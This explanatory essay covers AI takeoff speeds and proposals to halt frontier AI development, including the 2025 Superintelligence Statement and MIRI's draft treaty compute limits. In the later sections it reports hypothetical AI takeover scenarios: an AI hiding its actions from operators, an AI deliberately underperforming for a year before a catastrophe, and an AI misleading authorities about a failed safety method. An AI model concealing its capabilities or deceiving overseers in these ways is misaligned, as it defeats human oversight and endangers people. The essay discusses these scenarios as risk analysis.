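# Sudden or gradual AI takeoff, and when AI development should be halted

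## The two proposals and the question that divides them

Since 2023, AI researchers, public figures and advocacy groups have asked governments to limit AI development. They chiefly fear a system so capable that people could no longer control or stop it. Two proposals dominate the discussion. An early halt would stop frontier training, the training of the most capable general AI models of the day, well before superintelligence seems near. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at essentially all mental tasks. A superintelligence ban would outlaw only building such AI, and could leave weaker frontier systems lawful.

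Such a rule has to specify both what it forbids and when it begins to bind, and drafters can easily settle one and forget the other. A treaty banning superintelligence could enter into force tomorrow and still stop nobody for years if no laboratory could yet build it. Another treaty could ban every large training run but take effect only when an agreed sign of danger appeared. A trigger is the observation or capability level at which a halt or ban begins to bind. Some triggers are quantities an inspector can measure, such as the amount of computation in a training run. Others require judgement, such as whether a planned system would outperform everyone alive.

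### The 2023 letter and the 2025 Statement

The current debate began with *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. The institute published it on 22 March 2023, the month OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, and more than 31,000 people have signed it. The letter called on all AI laboratories to immediately pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange it quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Work to make existing models safer and more reliable could continue.

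The letter called for an early halt, and its signatories thought the condition for one had already been met. OpenAI had written that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and to agree on limits to the growth of computation. "That point is now," the signatories answered. The letter includes no way to measure "more powerful than GPT-4", and Fortune (2023) noted that it also lacks any account of how verification would work. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, declined to sign but was glad at first that the letter existed. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, on his site thezvi, he explained that he later changed his mind because opponents had spent years using the letter to mock anyone who warned about advanced AI, as if every such person wanted an immediate pause.

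The same institute later issued a one-sentence appeal, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported its launch on 22 October 2025. The signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supports it. In the institute's own poll, 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence before scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the status quo, according to the press release *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026).

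The Statement is fairly clear about what it forbids, but not about when it would stop anyone. It contains no computation limit and names no body to decide whether a given project counts. The definition is also inconsistent. The Statement's preamble describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", while the press release describes AI that outperforms all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, a lower threshold that a company might reach years earlier.

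Signatories disagree about what the statement demands. In the press release, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, calls it merely a demand for adequate safety measures, "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, describes it as an unequivocal call for a global ban and contrasts it with the temporary pause of 2023. Among opponents, the policy writer Dean Ball objected most to the "until proven safe" condition, because he could not see how existing research could proceed under it. Mowshowitz, who signed, observed by contrast that the loudest opponents do not expect superintelligence within the next few years. On their forecast, he argued, any reasonable version of the ban would leave AI development more or less alone for that long.

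The petition's wording could therefore require research to stop now or require nothing to stop until the 2030s. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, defended this vagueness by saying that people rightly demanded an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". That is a fair defence of a petition, but someone else still has to specify what would trigger a halt.

### The book and MIRI's draft agreement

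The most detailed attempts to write one come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that believes superintelligence built with anything like present methods would probably cause human extinction. Collier's *More Was Possible* recounts that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000, under another name, to build superintelligence. He soon turned his attention to the dangers instead. In September 2025 he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for an international halt.

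The best-known part of their proposal would make it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful AI processors of 2024 without international monitoring. Frontier training runs use tens of thousands. On the book's website, under *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, they concede that eight is a rough figure ("say"). They argue that if the limit is too low, a few people who could spend at least $270,000 on nine Nvidia H100 chips will have trouble with interesting projects, but if it is too high, everyone dies. They would also ban research into more efficient AI methods, since it could let people build dangerous systems on hardware too modest for anyone to monitor. Another page, *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, refers to a strictly enforced "international ban on frontier AI".

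MIRI's technical governance team turned the demand into treaty language. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, measure the size of a training run in FLOP, or floating-point operations, the single steps of arithmetic that a chip performs. Their limits, which they call best guesses, are these:

| Activity | Rule in the draft agreement |
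| --- | --- |
| Any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model ("post-training") above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Other training runs above 10²² FLOP | Only with written approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site, and only with techniques on an approved list |
| Training runs below 10²² FLOP | Free |
| A cluster of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s (about $500,000 in 2025) | Only in a declared facility, under monitoring |

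The chip rule and the training rule work together. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at best, so sixteen of them need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone who wanted to break the ban in secret would have to wait a long time or use a cluster big enough to attract attention. States would have 120 days from the agreement's entry into force to find their larger clusters and move them into declared facilities.

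The main ceiling is lower than the compute used to train some existing models. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using these models but could not train new ones at that scale. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit what a trained system can do, but nobody can confidently predict a system's abilities before training, so they limit the number of training operations instead and leave a margin for error.

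The margin would shrink if training methods kept improving. The team cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a laboratory could match DeepSeek-R1 within the 10²⁴ limit after about fifteen months. A single invention can also bring as large a gain as years of gradual improvement. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, produced a 7.2-fold saving on its own, according to the same research. For this reason, the draft also restricts research on AI algorithms and lets its technical body lower the thresholds immediately in an emergency. The change lasts thirty days unless it is approved by an Executive Council, whose only initial members are the United States and China. The halt might last decades. One condition the team suggests for lifting it is that alignment research (the work of making AI systems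 pursue the goals people intend) has a record of success over many years.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related version on the book's website, has the same computation limits and the same sixteen-chip threshold, which a footnote describes as twice the clearly safe limit in the book. Its approval process is more lenient, since a proposed run may go ahead if the international agency does not respond within thirty days, although the agency can extend its review. The website advises governments against smaller first steps that only keep a shutdown possible, on the view that the situation is already out of hand. The governance team instead offers a staged route to a halt, beginning with transparency and confidence-building, arguing that arms control has usually proceeded this way.

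MIRI's draft and the Statement both aim to ban superintelligence, and the draft also bans frontier training. In Article I of the draft, the parties promise not to develop superintelligence. Because nobody knows when further progress would produce it, they also promise not to permit activities that "materially advance" toward it. Under a clause in the definitions, anyone who trains past the limits without authorisation is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. Most of the practical difference between the two texts is in the trigger.

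### One training run under two rules

Suppose the Statement's prohibition and MIRI's draft were both law today, and a laboratory wanted to begin a training run of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the size of DeepSeek-R1's. An official applying the Statement would ask whether the run could produce AI that outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. DeepSeek-R1 came nowhere near that, and a new model of its size very probably would not either, even with better methods, so the run would be lawful. An official applying MIRI's draft would refuse the run because it uses four times the FLOP allowed, regardless of the model's expected capabilities.

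If the run were a hundred times larger, MIRI's answer would stay the same, but the official applying the Statement would have a harder decision. Mowshowitz reads the Statement as covering any action with "a substantial chance of being the proximate cause of superintelligence". Whether the official thinks the larger run has such a chance depends on how they expect capabilities to grow. An official who believes that one training run could take AI from roughly human ability to far beyond it might have to forbid the run today, while one who expects steady progress could allow it and several of its successors, and start refusing when models come close to superintelligence. Views about takeoff, the passage from AI roughly as capable as humans to superintelligence, can therefore determine when a superintelligence ban starts to restrict training, even if its wording never changes.

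Expectations about the speed of progress might therefore explain the whole disagreement. On this hypothesis, people who expect sudden jumps want the early halt, while people who expect gradual progress are willing to wait because they expect to notice the danger in time.

The match is imperfect, since many people who want a ban on superintelligence want it now. They want it in law before it would stop anyone, and some also want limits that apply well short of superintelligence. Soares signed the Statement, although he would have worded it differently, but he demands a much broader halt in his book. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), Anthony Aguirre, who runs the institute behind the Statement, proposes an international agency that would set legally binding limits on computation and could lower them as algorithms improve. Depending on where the agency set them, these limits could cover systems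 that nobody would call superintelligent. MIRI's team also gives reasons for not waiting that have little to do with sudden jumps in AI capability, such as the spread of AI chips to places where inspectors could not find them.

MIRI's critics have different objections. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives too little evidence for the claim in its title. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* responds to the philosopher William MacAskill, and the exchange includes the milder view that the risk of an AI takeover is high but not extreme. Collier, who shares the general worry about superintelligence, argues that the chip limits follow from a very specific set of beliefs about how AI will develop, and that the book's case fails without "some radical discontinuity", meaning a sudden break in the pace of progress. If progress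 is continuous, even fairly fast, she thinks people will get more than one chance to make superintelligence safe. Yudkowsky, replying to an earlier version of her essay, denied that his arguments depend on fast takeoff. If he is right, the most prominent advocate of an early halt is a counterexample to the hypothesis.

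## What makes a takeoff discontinuous, fast or short of warning

Collier objected that MIRI's case needs a discontinuity, and Yudkowsky answered that it does not need a fast takeoff. Both could be right, because a takeoff can be fast without being discontinuous. People who argue about takeoff often treat speed and discontinuity as one idea, along with how much warning there will be and whether a single project will be far ahead of the rest.

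### Four properties that come apart

A discontinuity is a single step in capability worth many years of progress at the earlier rate, and a takeoff without such steps is continuous. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, a forum essay, also counts a sudden increase in the rate of progress as a discontinuity, even if capability itself does not jump. Progress can become extremely fast without either kind of discontinuity. Suppose a capability takes eight years to double, then four, then two, then one, and so on (this is called hyperbolic growth). All the doublings, however many there are, fit into sixteen years, and the first takes half of that time.

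Speed is how long the takeoff lasts, which depends on where one starts and stops the clock.

The warning period is the time between a signal that could persuade decision-makers to act and the point when a halt would be too late. It depends on the AI systems, on what people can see, and on what would persuade them. A halt works only if the warning period is longer than the response time, which is the time needed to agree on, impose and enforce a halt once decision-makers have accepted the signal.

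Concentration is the degree to which one project holds the most advanced capability. If a single project leads, a halt has to bind fewer parties, but outsiders may not know how far that project has got. In his *Takeoff speeds report*, the researcher Tom Davidson expects a faster takeoff to be more concentrated, other things being equal, because advances have less time to spread around the world. But several laboratories using the same published methods could all advance quickly, and a single leader could advance slowly.

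The usual vocabulary obscures these differences. In *Takeoff speeds*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018) uses "fast takeoff" for a breakthrough within a small group, in contrast to a continuous acceleration spread more widely. "Fast" here means discontinuous and concentrated. In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, the forum writer Raemon complains that readers take "slow" to mean many years. He prefers the terms "smooth" and "sharp", and weakly expects a smooth takeoff to take less calendar time because AI would start contributing to AI development earlier.

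### Clock time and world output

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified AI takeoffs by how long it takes to get from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days, so a takeoff of eighteen months would count as moderate.

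Bostrom also measures the length of a takeoff only from the point when AI reaches human level. If AI improved visibly for a decade and then went from human level to superintelligence in three days, the takeoff would count as fast despite the decade of visible progress. That starting point is hard to identify for a system that beats experts in some fields and loses to novices in others.

Christiano's test uses world output, the total value of what the world produces in a year. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, quotes his definition of a slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over some four-year interval that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. If the intervals could overlap, almost any history would count as a slow takeoff, because output normally also doubles over a four-year interval that contains a one-year doubling. Doubling in four years means growth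 of about 19% a year, against about 3% recently, so in a slow takeoff the world would spend years in a plainly abnormal economy before the most extreme growth began.

Davidson restates the test as a ratio between successive doubling times. If output took 24 years to double, then 8, then 2, then 1, the ratios would be 3, 4 and 2. He calls a ratio of 4 or more fast and a ratio of 2 or less slow. In the historical estimates he used, the four doublings between 1100 and 1913 had ratios between 2 and 3, and the five since then all had ratios below 2. A takeoff could count as slow by this measure and still bring faster growth than any in the last nine centuries.

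### Jumps in years of progress

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) directly detects sudden jumps in progress, unlike Bostrom's classes or Christiano's test. It uses histories of technologies from sailing ships to chess programs, and measures a jump by how many years early the progress arrived. A jump of 10 to 100 years is a "moderate" discontinuity, and one of at least 100 years is "large". Both count as "substantial". A discontinuity is "robust" if a researcher also judges it a clear departure from an established trend.

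AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how to measure a discontinuity. A data point needs at least two earlier points to provide a trend for comparison. Researchers decide whether the earlier points follow a straight line or an exponential curve, leaning towards exponential in ambiguous cases, and calculate the average rate of progress between the first and last of them. They then work out how many years the new progress would have taken at that rate and subtract the years that actually passed.

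Here is the calculation for an invented score on some AI skill, with the early trend treated as exponential:

| Year | Score | Doublings since last point | Years per doubling before | Years of progress | Years elapsed | Discontinuity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2000 | 100 | | | | | |
| 2010 | 200 | 1 | | | 10 | No trend yet |
| 2020 | 400 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | None |
| 2022 | 3,200 | 3 | 10 | 30 | 2 | 28 years (moderate) |
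| 2024 | 25,600 | 3 | 4.4 | 13.2 | 2 | 11.2 years (moderate) |
| 2026 | 204,800 | 3 | 0.67 | 2 | 2 | None |

The score rises eightfold in each of the last three steps, but the discontinuity shrinks from 28 years to nothing. By 2022 the score had doubled five times in 22 years, and the 2024 result is compared with that faster rate. After two jumps in a row, AI Impacts generally accepts that a new trend has begun, so the 2026 result is compared with the pace since 2020, which is six doublings in four years. This is reasonable, since anyone following the score could have predicted the 2026 result, but it also means that very rapid progress stops counting as discontinuous once it has gone on for a while.

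The choice of curve can determine whether a result counts as a discontinuity. If the researchers had drawn a straight line through the first three points, the earlier rate would have been 15 points a year, and the 2022 result would have been a large discontinuity of about 185 years. The points in this series clearly curve upwards, which rules out a straight line, but the right curve can be less obvious in real data. AI Impacts found eleven moderate discontinuities in the tonnage of Royal Navy battleships when it assumed linear or exponential progress, but none of more than ten years when it assumed hyperbolic progress.

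Whether progress looks discontinuous can also depend on what is measured. Nuclear weapons delivered about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate in energy released per weight of explosive, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar. If a measure stays at zero until the first success, that success counts as infinitely many years of progress in one step. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* leaves such cases out of its count. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do virtually any mental task a person can.

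### The time horizon

For AI systems themselves, much of the recent debate uses the time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced it in 2025. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, have the model attempt the same tasks, and fit a curve for how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer. One can write the curve as

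p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, b sets how steeply success falls away, and h is the 50% horizon, since p is one half when t equals h. If b is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of two hours has an 80% horizon of only thirty minutes.

The hours in a time horizon measure the difficulty of tasks. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in five minutes, and it can't necessarily work unsupervised for two hours on any task it is given. The time it takes for horizons to double across a series of models measures the speed of progress, and a model far above the trend might be a discontinuity. Horizons can show the length of the warning period only if someone can say at what horizon the danger begins.

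### A smooth curve that doubles every few months

Suppose the time horizon doubles exactly every three months. Every new model lies on the trend, so there is no discontinuity. Yet the horizon grows sixteenfold a year and goes from one hour to 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, in under three years.

AI Impacts' cut-offs are also nearly impossible to reach on a curve this steep. A model with a horizon a thousand times longer than its predecessor's would be about ten doublings, or two and a half years, ahead. A moderate discontinuity is a ten-year jump, which would take forty doublings at once, or roughly a trillionfold gain. The lack of such a jump in a fast-moving field is therefore weak evidence that nothing startling happened. For example, AI Impacts reports no ten-year jump for AlexNet, the program whose success in a 2012 image-recognition contest set off the rush into deep learning,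 when it compares AlexNet's error rate with those from the contest's two previous years.

Progress that is smooth on one measure can still feel abrupt to the people living through it. A passage from the blog Astral Codex Ten, copied on a wiki page headed *Industrial Revolution*, describes a hypothetical AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year, while people can measure it only vaguely. After six years its IQ is about 73, below the human average of 100. A year later it is 219, beyond any human. If what matters is whether the AI can outwit the people guarding it, nearly all of the change comes in the seventh year. Near the point where it becomes able to do so, a small increase in its ability causes a large change in outcome, which is known as a threshold effect.

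### When capability and output diverge

The forum post *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* applies the same idea to Christiano's test. It divides the economy into a part driven by AI and a much larger part driven by everything else. Even if the AI part grows steadily, it hardly affects the total until it is about as big as the rest, and by then AI may be close to transforming everything.

Christiano replied with a simple model in which AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, so world output is the sum of AI output and human output. If AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling of the total begins when AI output equals human output. If human output grows at 3% a year, the world economy grows by about 4%, 6%, 11%, 24% and 53% in the five years before that doubling begins. It more than doubles over the last four of those years, so the takeoff is only just slow by Christiano's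 definition.

If AI output quadruples every year instead, the one-year doubling begins earlier, when AI output is about half of human output. The economy has grown only about 1.7-fold over the preceding four years, so the takeoff counts as fast, even though AI output follows a smooth curve in both cases. Christiano expects the real economy to be more gradual than his model in some respects, partly because people and AI will produce more together than they would separately. A commenter who disagreed thought this effect was small enough to ignore.

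Capability could also jump while output barely moves, so Davidson separates takeoff in capability from takeoff in impact. In his economic model, if the stock of buildings and machines and the level of technology stay fixed, even an infinite supply of mental labour raises world output only about fourfold. Regulation could limit the effect further, and in his extreme case AI has almost no economic impact until a system that nobody controls suddenly takes power. He therefore prefers to measure the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of mental tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them, weighting each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that the changes to working practices would pay for themselves and take less than a year. He concedes that nobody can straightforwardly measure this today.

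Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, has a more basic objection to using output. He argues that what matters is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, and that this may well come before output accelerates. Advancing AI would cause both, but they may require different abilities and follow after different delays. Accelerating the whole economy means designing products, building factories and displacing established firms, with AI cheap enough to replace workers in many jobs. One very capable system that costs a million dollars a day to run could not do that, but it might be able to guide a political faction to power. If the safety method used to build it had failed, it might only need to help persuade the authorities that the method had worked, as plenty of respected people would already believe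 and say.

Kokotajlo cites European expansion as a historical precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world output did not start growing rapidly until around 1850.

He also describes two futures in which Christiano's test would be misleading. In one, a government requisitions the country's main computing centres and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI is clever enough to neutralise its opponents, and the point of no return soon passes. Economic output then doubles over four years before it doubles in one, because the AI is too expensive to transform the economy quickly, so the takeoff counts as slow. In the other, AI products take years to reach the market. By the time a dangerous system exists, everyone is already alarmed and people have learned from many small accidents what to look for. Economic growth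 later jumps from 3% to 300% a year, so the takeoff counts as fast.

Kokotajlo would instead call a takeoff slow to the extent that, before the point of no return, there are smaller failures to learn from, AI systems differ from one another, people widely fear the risk, many projects share in the progress, and the world is already changing in strange ways. He admits this is imprecise. It also combines how much warning there is with how concentrated progress is among projects, which a government deciding when to halt would want to know separately.

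According to Kokotajlo, Christiano still expected output to accelerate first, because AI products will have far shorter development cycles than earlier technologies and firms could deploy them before much better versions exist. He also objected to the historical precedent. His reply is somewhat persuasive for AI sold as software, and less so for AI that has to wait for factories or permits. But even if he is right about the usual order of events, a government that waited for output figures would be relying on AI to follow that order when an exception could be disastrous.

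### Progress that the public sees only at release

If a laboratory's best system improves steadily every month but the company releases nothing for three years, progress that looks gradual to staff will look to everyone else like three years of no change followed by a sudden jump.

In this case, AI Impacts' method assigns the whole gain to the day of release, because it records the best result known at each date and dates progress to the end of the period in which it must have happened. But it also subtracts the years since the last known result, so three years of progress at the old rate, released after three years of silence, counts as no discontinuity. Outsiders could in principle have predicted the release from the earlier trend, though they would have had to trust that trend for three years with no data. If the laboratory had sped up during those years, the public record would show a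 discontinuity even though the laboratory's own records showed none.

Kokotajlo considers a larger version, in which rival superpowers keep most of the best AI research off the market, so the progress does not show up even in world output. In either version, staff might have years to raise the alarm while legislators have no warning, and a halt triggered by public test results could not take effect until the system was released.

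### How much warning a continuous curve leaves

The practical attraction of continuity is that people can extrapolate. If capability doubles at a steady pace, the warning period is

W = d × log₂(D/S)

where d is the doubling time, D is the level of capability at which a halt comes too late, and S is the level at which decision-makers get a signal that could move them. The logarithm is simply the number of doublings between S and D. With a doubling time of one year, a signal at one sixteenth of the dangerous level gives four years' warning. With a doubling time of three months it gives one year, and a signal at half the dangerous level gives three months. All these curves are equally continuous. If the doubling time shrinks along the way, the warning is shorter still.

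*Davidson on takeoff speeds*, another Astral Codex Ten post, compares this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest, which rises continuously but is too steep to ski down safely. It reports Davidson's forecast that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and at most another year to become significantly superhuman. On that forecast, a government that acted at the 20% mark would have perhaps four years before significantly superhuman AI, and one that waited until AI could do most jobs would have less, even if progress were continuous throughout.

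A discontinuity does not rule out a long warning period. An early accident or a persuasive theory could convince governments of the danger a decade before the jump, if they were willing to act on such evidence. But a jump removes the chance to wait for stronger signals just below the dangerous level.

A continuous takeoff can therefore still give little warning. Suppose that governments need two years to agree on a halt and enforce it. If capability doubles every year, they can wait until it reaches a quarter of the dangerous level. If it doubles every three months, they have to start at 1/256 of that level, when AI systems may not look dangerous at all.

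## Why some expect a jump in capability and others a steady climb

The debate over whether AI capability will jump or climb steadily predates today's AI systems. In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson debated the question with Yudkowsky. Hanson expected AI to change the world over decades, as industrial machinery had. Yudkowsky expected the transition to unimaginable superintelligence to take between a few hours and a few years. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts how Christiano later became the leading defender of gradual progress with his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, though he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

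In September 2021 Yudkowsky wrote a running commentary on that essay, and he and Christiano then argued for hours in an online chat. The transcript is the most direct confrontation between the two views, although the two men often fail to address each other's points.

### Chimpanzees and humans

Arguments for a jump usually start with human evolution. A human brain has the same main parts as a chimpanzee's but is three or four times larger. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that humans have no extra "engineering" module to explain why they reached the moon and chimpanzees did not. Our ancestors' brains grew and improved in small steps, and an enormous gap in ability opened up quickly on an evolutionary timescale. The page argues that the same can probably happen with AI.

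Astral Codex Ten adds that going from a rhesus monkey to a chimpanzee took roughly the same fourfold increase in neurons as going from a chimpanzee to a human, but made little difference. So the same increase can matter little at one point on the scale and a great deal at another. AI models grow in larger steps. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had over a hundred times as many parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) as GPT-2, from 2019. Perhaps most increases of that size only improve the product somewhat, but one produces a system that can conquer the world.

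Astral Codex Ten also estimates how long AI might take to cross the gap between chimpanzee and human intelligence. About seven million years of intermediate steps separate chimpanzees from humans, out of about 500 million years of animal evolution. The same fraction of AI's history since 1955 is about one year. A chimpanzee-level AI could hardly double world output, so going from there to human level in a year would be a fast takeoff by Christiano's test. But the blog calls the comparison "very very unlikely and forced", and there is no reason why the two histories should run at proportional speeds.

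Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting for technological ability. A chimpanzee's survival hardly depends on designing tools, doing science or accumulating culture, so simple changes that would have made chimpanzees far better at these things could go unused for millions of years. AI developers, however, constantly select for usefulness. If a simple change made their systems ten times more useful, they would make it early, while the systems were still weak in other ways, and usefulness would rise steadily. Astral Codex Ten compares evolution to a company that designs brilliant products for years but forgets to have a sales department. Its sales jump when it opens one, but few companies make that mistake.

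AI Impacts also argues that humans may owe their success less to better individual brains than to language and the sharing of inventions across a population. It adds that if extra brain size does bring outsized gains, developers should already be using very large amounts of hardware by the time AI gets near human level. A jump would then happen only if it suddenly became possible to add more hardware.

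Yudkowsky thought the example still held. Natural selection adds a few genes at a time, and the genes that helped people chip handaxes and outwit one another turned out to be enough, with some added culture, for building nuclear plants. He concluded that there must be some fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like mind that makes it competent across a huge range of subjects, and that AI researchers could stumble on it whether or not evolution was selecting for it. He thought Christiano had shown only that AI might develop differently from brains, and had then gone back to assuming smooth progress because it felt like the default.

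*Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a forum post that criticises Christiano's reply, reports that writing it moved its author only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. One commenter on the post thought Christiano's concession helped the case for a sudden takeoff, arguing that if simple changes would have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture, simple changes to neural networks might improve them just as abruptly.

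The anatomy and the gap in achievement are facts, but extending them from brains to AI is an analogy. It depends on whether developers would find the crucial change early, in a weak system, or late, in a strong one. Christiano's reply is good if people trying to make AI useful would run into the change, but much weaker if the change brings no benefit until several other abilities are in place. The chimpanzee case can show that minds are capable of such a jump, but one lineage is not enough to tell how often it happens, and Astral Codex Ten ended up giving the case little weight.

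### Fission and threshold effects

Nuclear fission is the usual illustration of a threshold effect. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, and some of these split other atoms. The multiplication factor k is the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before. If a reaction starts with N₀ neutrons, then after n generations it has

N = N₀ × kⁿ

| Multiplication factor | Neutrons after 100 generations, per starting neutron | After 1,000 generations |
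| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
| 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 1.001 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| 1.01 | 2.7 | About 21,000 |

Christiano remarked that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky agreed but thought the interval might be a month or an hour, just as the nuclear pile in Chicago was almost critical an hour before it became critical. Adding a little uranium smoothly raises k, the average number of new fissions each fission causes, from 0.99 to 1.01. The atoms split in exactly the same way at both values, but the reaction dies out at 0.99 and grows exponentially at 1.01.

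Crossing the threshold doesn't by itself determine how fast capability grows. Yudkowsky's own figures were 0.999 and 1.001, which after a thousand generations give only 0.37 and 2.7. They need about ten thousand generations to differ as much as 0.99 and 1.01 do after a thousand. In a bomb, where a generation lasts roughly a hundred-millionth of a second, ten thousand generations take a tenth of a millisecond. If each generation were a new AI model and took six months, they would take 5,000 years. For AI to take off suddenly after crossing such a threshold, the generations must be short or the factor must rise well above one, which depends on how much AI research speeds up when AI does it.

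People who understood fission could also tell when they were nearing its threshold. When k is below one and a steady trickle of neutrons enters a pile from outside, the neutron population settles at 1/(1 − k) times the trickle. That is ten times at k = 0.9 and a hundred times at k = 0.99, so the readings climb steeply as the pile approaches criticality. The physicists in Chicago took measurements as they stacked the layers and could estimate how many more they needed.

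Nobody has a formula like that for intelligence, and *If Anyone Builds It* rests much of its case on this. Nobody knows what took our ancestors over the threshold. It could have been communication, abstract concepts, a mixture of many things, or something researchers haven't thought of. So nobody can tell how far a current model is from an equivalent point. Another three- or fourfold increase in size might be enough, or it might take an entirely new design and a decade of research. The page answers the question in its title with "Probably", and treats the uncertainty as a reason to act early.

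That is a sound argument against confidence that no threshold is near, but it is not evidence that one is near. Someone who knows nothing about where a threshold lies should also take seriously that it is distant, or that AI has no such threshold. *AGI is not a milestone*, an essay on normaltech.ai, goes further, arguing that no clear capability threshold has particular significance and that comparing AGI to nuclear weapons reliably leads people to wrong predictions and counterproductive recommendations.

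Yudkowsky also described thresholds in an AI's surroundings. An AI that can hide 95% of the meaning of its actions from its operators has good reason to do nothing suspicious, because they would catch it, but one that can hide everything has good reason to act. A small gain in the AI's ability to hide its actions would therefore change its behaviour completely. In Astral Codex Ten's version, an AI that wants to destroy humanity has an IQ of 200, which doubles every six months, and expects to need an IQ of 800 to build the necessary weapon. Its best plan is to act dim for a year. Its capability would grow smoothly, but people would see a year of disappointing progress followed by a catastrophe.

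This last argument depends on AI systems having goals that conflict with ours and being able to pursue them strategically, not on comparisons with chimpanzees or uranium. Researchers can at least look for such goals and abilities. Someone could accept all of Christiano's account of capability and still find this argument worrying.

### A missing piece

A jump could also come from AI gaining a single ability it lacks. Suppose a job requires five abilities, and an AI succeeds only if all five work. If four work 99% of the time and the fifth works 5% of the time, the AI succeeds at about 5% of jobs. Raising the fifth to 95% lets it succeed at about 91%, even though the other four haven't changed. The If Anyone Builds It page suggests long-term memory and continuous learning as possible missing abilities, and says there could be a dozen others.

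This calculation produces a jump only if the missing ability arrives more or less all at once. If the fifth ability improved gradually from 5% to 95% over ten years, success at the job would rise gradually too.

Advanced AI might arrive all at once if intelligence is simple. AI Impacts calls this the "one algorithm" argument and gives some reasons to believe it: evolution found human intelligence fairly quickly, and the mental moves needed for Go may, for all anyone knows, be most of what a large class of intellectual work requires. A simple, valuable idea can appear in one step, but people have had many such ideas, and large jumps in technology are still rare. AI Impacts would find the argument compelling if there were strong reason to think that intelligence is unusually simple even among inventions, and if simple inventions caused jumps more often than its researchers had noticed. If deep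 learning, the method behind today's AI, is already the one algorithm, most of what remains is adding hardware, which people usually do gradually.

Christiano called the missing piece the "secret sauce" and objected that AI applications had not depended much on single insights. Yudkowsky cited the transformer as a decisive insight for predicting text. He also pointed to systems that don't work at all until someone learns the right training trick. Christiano agreed that this happens to individual projects all the time, but argued that it doesn't happen to the best system in a field, because the leading projects have already found the easy improvements.

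Christiano and Yudkowsky came closer to agreeing about generality. Christiano argued that if being able to learn anything is so useful, designers will accept slower, more expensive systems to get that ability as early as possible, so the first general systems will be weak. Yudkowsky thought this "very plausibly true", but he didn't see why it would make the next few years calm. In his view, once a weak general system exists, somebody will be excited enough to give it a hundred times more computing power.

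### The sharp left turn

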